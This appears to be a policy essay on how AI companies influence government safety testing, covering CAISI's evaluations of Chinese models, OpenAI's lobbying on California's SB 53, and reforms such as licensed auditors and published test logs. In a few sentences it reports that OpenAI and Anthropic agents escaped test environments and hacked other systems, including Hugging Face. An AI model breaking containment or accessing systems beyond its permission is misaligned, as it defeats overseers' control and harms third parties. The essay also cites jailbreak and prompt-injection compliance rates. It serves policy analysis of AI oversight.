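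A useful test of a design tool would measure whether its designs work. Suppose a laboratory wants a protein that survives high temperatures. Without the tool, 1 of the 50 variants it makes succeeds, and with the tool, 5 of 50 do. The tool has made the search five times as productive, but a set of written questions wouldn't show this. The people who benefit are also likely to be trained scientists, while the AI companies' best-known thresholds concern novices. A chatbot might help novices benefit too by operating the tool for them, so testers would also need to examine the two together.

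Gupta and Reddie write that rules that treat computing power as a measure of danger can miss specialized systems that need little of it. They give two military examples. Ukraine uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on modest hardware, and researchers built a Chinese-origin dataset for recognizing radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. They would define a weaponized capability by what a system can do, so a system able to design new pathogens would count regardless of its size or its developer's intentions.

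In 2023, US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. SB 53 covers only models with broad training data and general uses, so it probably excludes most specialized models.

Independent experts would probably have kept some rule for biological models, so this is the clearest case where the existing standards differ from what they would choose. But the gap spares the makers of those models a burden, and there is no sign that a leading lab asked for it. Dickinson warns that early regulation of a technology may lock in its first designs. That explains the gap better than lobbying does, because officials wrote most of these tests and rules when concern about AI centered on chatbots.

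### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

Chinese developers have a more direct complaint, that an American agency compared their models unfavorably with American ones. CAISI has tested several models from DeepSeek and from Moonshot AI, the company that makes Kimi:

| Published | Chinese model | American models in the comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark |
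| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Behind the leaders on cyber and software tasks |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Unnamed leading models | Well behind on cyber tasks |

The 2025 tests of DeepSeek used 19 benchmarks, some private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the largest gaps in ability were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

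The differences in security were much larger. Testers exposed models to malicious instructions while the models carried out tasks for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as the leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get past refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

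Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to promote American AI. He said they made it clear "that American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece. He makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the dispute, but some of his objections are reasonable. Outsiders cannot reproduce private benchmarks. CAISI also left out Llama and Mistral, two well-known open model families. Including them would have helped readers tell whether DeepSeek was unusually weak or whether open models in general have fewer safeguards. Hartford is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because it included OpenAI's gpt-oss, but one model is a weak basis for comparison.

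Hartford also accuses NIST of conflating the risks of DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with those of its downloadable models, which need not send data anywhere. That criticism may be fair when applied to the political message, but the tests used locally run copies of the models, as TechRepublic reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The argument over DeepSeek V4 Pro is more technical. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model performing about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

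CAISI reached that figure with a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between them determines the model's chance of success. Each additional 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 13 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

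Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three of CAISI's nine benchmarks explain the large gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. GPT-5.5 led by an average of 35 percentage points on those three, but by only 4 on the other six. CAISI built one of the three privately, scored another differently from that benchmark's public leaderboard, and ran only part of the third on DeepSeek V4, estimating the rest.

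This doesn't mean CAISI picked benchmarks to embarrass DeepSeek, because it committed to its overall set in advance. Three of the other six benchmarks are mathematics tests on which both models scored at least 96 percent, so they could not show a large gap. A private test is also harder for a developer to train on, which is a good reason to use one. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

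Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI gave every model the same simple software for longer tasks, while developers train models to work with more elaborate tools. Using the same software makes scores easier to compare, but it may understate what each model can do, and by different amounts. Brand thinks the true gap between open and closed models is smaller than Lambert does.

Other estimates of the gap are somewhat smaller:

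- DeepSeek's technical paper puts V4 about three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.
- Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.
- In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any nationality had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

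CAISI's eight months is toward the high end, but it is close enough to Epoch's seven that bias is not needed to explain it.

CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese developers. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, though in 2025 it had reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35 percent lower cost. In another CAISI evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8 percent.

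The British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model got an average of 17 steps into a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On a benchmark of 41 browser-engine flaws, it scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Its overall cyber rating is less certain than the other models' ratings because it rests on that benchmark alone.

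For these tests of ability, the testers switched off the American models' external filters. This made the American models look better to readers who treat a high score as a mark of quality, but it also made them look more dangerous, because the score measures skill at attacking computers.

CAISI's choice of what to publish is harder to defend, because buyers can read a whole report on the weaknesses of a Chinese model but nothing similar from CAISI on an American one. CAISI released its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026 despite the reported halt in publication, further evidence that the halt applied mainly to American models. The Kimi report does not name the American models it used for comparison, though the GLM report gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

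That asymmetry helps the leading labs sell their products. Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI's published research for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" in a letter asking the White House to let the center keep publishing (Budd, 2026). But the government has its own motive, as the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results, and there is no evidence that a lab asked for this. Independent experts would probably also have found that the Chinese models were behind American ones and easier to misuse, but they would be much less likely to publish full reports only on foreign companies.

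### OpenAI's letter to California

OpenAI's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom is the best direct evidence of a leading lab trying to make its existing commitments count as legal compliance. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, sent it on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane 2025), he asked California to treat developers as compliant once they signed the EU Code of Practice, a similar framework, or "a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency".

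A company would have qualified by signing either the Code or an agreement with CAISI. OpenAI would have qualified on both grounds, because it already had an agreement with CAISI and had announced the week before that it would sign the Code.

Lehane argued for relying on federal testers because they can use sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacks. That is a good argument against making California run its own weapons tests, but a poor one for waiving the duties in SB 53, which mostly concern publishing a safety framework, following it and reporting incidents. No public description of the CAISI agreements includes equivalent duties, and the agreements are voluntary. The EU Code was a closer substitute, since it also requires companies to write and follow a framework.

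*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, calls the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage". *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, defends a related OpenAI request for federal law to override state AI laws. It argues that separate state rules raise compliance costs and could let California set policy for the whole country. Avoiding duplicate rules is a legitimate aim, and independent experts might have accepted proof of equivalent work done elsewhere. But they probably would not have accepted a signature on a voluntary agreement whose text no outsider had seen.

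The letter is weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear. If the letter is taken at face value, he wanted lighter duties for OpenAI and none for start-ups. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would be an attempt at corrosive capture.

Lehane's request mostly failed. Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks later without the broad exemption, with only the narrower provision on federal incident-reporting rules. According to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the law reflects a report on frontier AI that Newsom had called for. That report came out in June, two months before Lehane wrote. The law does spare small companies its main duties, as Lehane had asked, but lawmakers had obvious reasons of their own to spare them.

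### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

A year later, in August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make the same law tougher. Its global affairs team proposed that SB 53 require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The proposal came the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, as saying that such rules would push "more costs on the developers of models" and could shield established companies from competition. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards took substantial engineering work, used a good deal of computing power and delayed its research. It would lose little from a law requiring its rivals to add similar safeguards, because it has already built its own.

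But the proposal also addresses what went wrong at OpenAI. The agents escaped during an evaluation, before release, when a law that mainly requires published plans and incident reports could do little to stop them. Independent experts could easily have recommended the same change. Kimura thinks the rules might both help OpenAI and be necessary. The rules would not apply to start-ups unless California also lowered its revenue threshold.

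### Disputes among the labs and rules they could not stop

The leading labs often want different rules. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about SB 1047 and SB 53. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter, favoring federal regulation, and lobbied unsuccessfully against SB 53. The two companies now disagree about limits on perplexity.

These disputes are evidence that the labs don't act as a bloc, though a single lab could still capture a rule. They also make a rule's fit with a lab's practices a less reliable sign of influence, because when two leading labs want opposite things, whatever officials decide will suit one of them. A critic could cite SB 53's close fit with Anthropic's existing practices as evidence of capture. But if Newsom had accepted OpenAI's proposal instead, the law would have fitted OpenAI even better, and the critic could have made the same argument.

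Federal officials also rejected the 14-day review that some in the industry wanted, and they left the cyber threshold to the NSA. These decisions show that officials can refuse the labs when a dispute is public or security agencies are involved. They are weaker evidence about the design of biological tests, because a lab could argue for its preferred test in a technical meeting and the public might never learn that officials had considered a different one.

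## Ways to limit company influence over tests

No single reform would limit every kind of company influence. For example, a law that forces a lab to hand over a model does little about an official who hopes to work there. Few of the main proposals have a track record in AI, so some of the best evidence comes from other industries.

### A legal right of access

A legal right of access prevents a lab from responding to an unwelcome test result by sharing less next time, as it can under a voluntary agreement. The European Commission gained such a right on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission appoint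 independent experts to do the testing, so the company does not choose its evaluator.

The Act's main weakness is that it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU can compel tests of a released model but still relies on companies to volunteer access before release, when a test could do the most good.

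Forcing companies to submit models for testing could also make them less cooperative. When Anthropic worked with the American and British testers on its safeguards, it gave them internal documents and spoke to them daily. A lab that resented an order could supply only the model.

The United States has no comparable law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing at the Department of Energy in a 2025 bill. In September 2026 they pressed for a vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The next day, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", and for mandatory independent audits.

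### A statute and stable funding for CAISI

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would establish CAISI in law and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. That is ten times what Congress sets aside now and more than the $84 million that IFP estimated the center would need. Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money.

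The center could also charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licenses, up to the cost of its work. It could spend the fees without another vote in Congress, which would protect it from budget cuts. Some of its money would then come from the companies it tests, but they could not refuse to pay the fees the way they can refuse to provide a model.

The draft requires the center's director to consult the White House science office, several departments and the intelligence agencies about evaluation methods, but not companies. It does give labs a new form of control, because information that a company shares with the center could not become public without the company's consent, and no government could use it to regulate that company. These protections might encourage labs to share bad results, but they would also let labs block publication of those results. They are also hard to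 reconcile with the center's duty to refer problems found in audits to the attorney general.

The draft would do little to protect the center from political control. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term, and the center would expire after three years. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

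In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would empower a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, rather than CAISI's director, to license auditors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July and lists no later action as of September.

Funding may be the harder part. In June the House Science Committee considered H.R. 9363, which appears to be a separate bill on CAISI. Members withdrew one amendment to authorize funding and another to let "the Center" hire enough technical experts. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI legislation that include a federal testing role, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*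 (2026) reported. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Limits on moving between labs and testers

Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a lab they had tested would reduce their incentive to please it. Federal ethics law already bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but it does not stop them from taking a job at such a lab.

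A two-year ban on returning to industry would make it hard for a center with perhaps 30 staff to recruit, because some of the best candidates would refuse the job. A ban on hiring labs' former employees would deprive the center of even more expertise. A less restrictive rule would keep new recruits from working on tests of their former employer for a year or two and publish a list of who had stepped aside. None of these rules would help with officials who have never worked at a lab but admire the people who do.

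Better pay would make officials less eager to leave. The June draft would let the commerce secretary pay technical staff outside the usual federal scales, up to a ceiling tied to the vice president's salary. But it also calls for the director's recommendations on rotations and fellowships that draw on private-sector expertise, which would increase movement both ways between government and the private sector.

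### Public records of what companies ask for

An agency could publish a log of the changes that companies request to its tests, with its decision on each request and the reasons. An entry might read: "Company A asked us to drop 12 questions because the answers had leaked. We confirmed 9 leaks and kept the other 3 questions. The model's score fell from 52 to 48 percent." An entry like this reveals nothing about weapons. Over several years, the log would show whether companies mostly report errors that make their models look too dangerous, and how often officials agree.

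The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, already has a similar rule. For many pending regulations, people who meet privately with its officials must file a public summary of what they said. CAISI invites public comment on its draft guidance on good testing, but that guidance is much more general than the test given to a particular model.

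The FRONTIER Act would require public comment on regulations, but not necessarily on the tests themselves, because auditors would propose their benchmarks in license applications. If company requests were logged, engineers might speak less freely, and some requests would move to unrecorded phone calls. Limiting the log to requests that would change a task, a scoring rule or a threshold, and publishing it after a few months, would reduce both problems.

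### Independent tests and reporting standards

In December 2024 Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and solutions, but outsiders could not check whether it kept to the agreement. A similar arrangement for a biological weapons test would be much more serious.

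Tests written and held by bodies without lab funding would avoid this. SecureBio and LAB-Bench have shown that outsiders can write useful biology tests. But someone has to keep paying for new questions. If private benchmark makers will spend too little, as Esposito and Zhang argue, governments are the obvious funders.

Test questions written by outsiders would still pass through the developer's computers if the model runs there, and testers would have to trust the developer not to keep a copy. Running the model on government hardware would solve this but would require the lab to hand over its most valuable files.

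A less expensive option is a reporting standard, such as the one McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability, and how people did on the same tasks. These details would help a reader notice a weak human comparison or a hurried test. The standard is voluntary, and McCaslin and colleagues consulted people at frontier AI companies while developing it. It also cannot prevent a company from choosing an easy test and describing it thoroughly.

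### Seats for open-weight and smaller developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commented on the unpublished federal framework before most of their competitors had seen it. Giving smaller and open-weight developers a formal role would make such a head start less likely. The June draft requires officials to consult academics, the "open-source community", businesses and public bodies when they write regulations on frontier models.

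Small companies may lack the staff to take part, and they also have their own interests. For example, a developer of open-weight models might well argue for a lenient rule on safeguards that users can remove. More seats for industry would make it harder for the largest labs to hurt their rivals, but every developer might still prefer an easy test, so independent biosecurity experts would need seats too.

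The FRONTIER Act protects small developers mainly by exempting them from its framework and audit rules, which apply to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says this lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape".

The bill has the same computing threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise it but not lower it. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less computing than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The bill is meant for the largest labs, but it could therefore miss many of their best models.

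### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the signatories. The two-page document calls for four layers of protection, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

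1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

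The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish.

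Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The companies also appear to be writing the standards due in January. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The report names no outside author for the standards, and under the Accord the companies will meet regularly to establish standards. Officials could still influence the standards through the task force.

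An auditor under this arrangement may correctly confirm that a model stayed below the lab's own threshold but miss the most important question, which is whether independent experts would have set a lower one. Audits under the Accord could therefore catch a lab that ignores its own rules, but the lab still decides what those rules are.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave a major risk out of its report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside review of auditors' work, at a cost smaller developers can afford. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, also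 wants rules for auditors, partly to protect careful firms from cheaper, less careful ones.

Both firms stand to gain from such rules. Schellman already sells accredited AI audits, so an accreditation requirement could bring it clients and shut out nonprofit evaluators that know more about dangerous abilities. The objections are still sound, and the Accord does lack the definitions Desai wants.

The FRONTIER Act would make outside audits a legal duty and add some of the missing rules:

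| | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | The company, from licensed auditors |
| Rules on independence | None defined | No financial stake in each other; pay cannot depend on results | License requires independence from the AI industry |
| What the auditor judges | Whether internal controls work | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether the framework and protections are adequate |
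| Who gets the report | The board committee | The public and officials, with redactions | The under secretary and the company, at the same time |

The strictest rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers' auditors could conclude that a company's threshold is too high, which an auditor who checks only compliance could not do. Sending the audit report to the government and the company at the same time also prevents the company from softening it first.

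OpenAI has endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support is weak evidence that it is trying to keep out start-ups, because the few companies that would face the strictest rules could all easily afford the audits. Others in the industry had objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

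### Licensed private regulators

The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors resemble an earlier proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would decide what results they want from AI regulation and license private companies to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy the services of one of these private regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would revoke the license of any that failed to get the required results.

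Private regulators could pay higher salaries than CAISI can and change their methods faster than a legislature can. The government would not need to design every test itself. The private regulators would regulate Clark's own company, among others.

The usual objection to letting developers choose a private regulator is that they would pick a lenient one. Suppose one regulator requires extra protection when 25 percent of amateurs succeed at a dangerous task with a model's help, and another only when 35 percent do. If 30 percent succeed with a developer's model, that developer will avoid the first regulator. After a few years the strict regulator may have no clients, even if its threshold was the right one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies rated many of those securities far too highly.

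Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to remove lenient regulators, which works best when failures are visible. If a private regulator approves unsafe elevators, people will soon get hurt. If it underestimates biological risk, years may pass without an attack, and its record will look as good as a careful competitor's. The FRONTIER Act would revoke an auditor's license unless the models it approved kept catastrophic risk below their expected benefits. But nobody can observe that balance directly, so officials would have to test some models themselves. The government would therefore still need a capable CAISI, or something like it, to check private regulators' work.

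Taking the choice of auditor away from companies would address the problem more directly, and there is good evidence that this can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

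An AI version could assign licensed auditors by lot, pay them from a fund that all the large labs contribute to, and have CAISI repeat a sample of the tests. It would be harder to run than the Indian program, because few auditors are qualified and dangerous abilities are harder to measure than smoke. Labs would also object to sharing secrets with a firm they had not chosen. But the FRONTIER Act already requires them to give auditors unredacted records, and random assignment would add little to the risk of a leak.

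### Publishing enough without helping an attacker

Most of these reforms work better when outsiders can see how a test was made. But publishing everything would be reckless, because even a list of the steps models fail at would show an attacker which ones need human help.

The facts an outsider needs to judge company influence are mostly different from the facts an attacker wants. A tester could divide them into three groups:

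- **Published with the results:** who took part, how many days they had, which version of the model they tested, how they drew out its ability, which people they compared it with, what threshold they set in advance, and what changes the company asked for.
- **Published later:** old questions that experts have checked for dangerous content.
- **Shown only to reviewers with security clearance:** current questions and answers, records of the model's attempts, and intelligence about real attackers.

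Neither the testing agency nor the labs should choose the reviewers. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science and already carry out some classified studies, could choose them. The reviewers could publish a short opinion on whether the test was sound and whether any changes had weakened it.

Testers could also prove that they had not secretly changed a test. Before testing starts, they would run the file of questions and scoring rules through a standard program that produces a short code, called a cryptographic hash, and publish the code. The code reveals nothing useful about the questions, but changing even one word in the file would change the code. A cleared reviewer could later check that the file still matched the published code. This takes almost no time or money, though it cannot show that the original test was good.

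Deciding how much to publish about scores is harder. An exact score might tell an attacker which model to use, but "below the threshold" could mean either 5 percent or 34 percent when the threshold is 35 percent. Officials could publish a range and give the exact score to the reviewers, who would notice if the threshold kept rising just before scores reached it.

The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to companies' own reports. A developer could black out passages to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets, but would have to explain each redaction and send the under secretary a complete copy. The developer would decide first what to hide, and could also withhold details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover much of what an outside expert would want to check.
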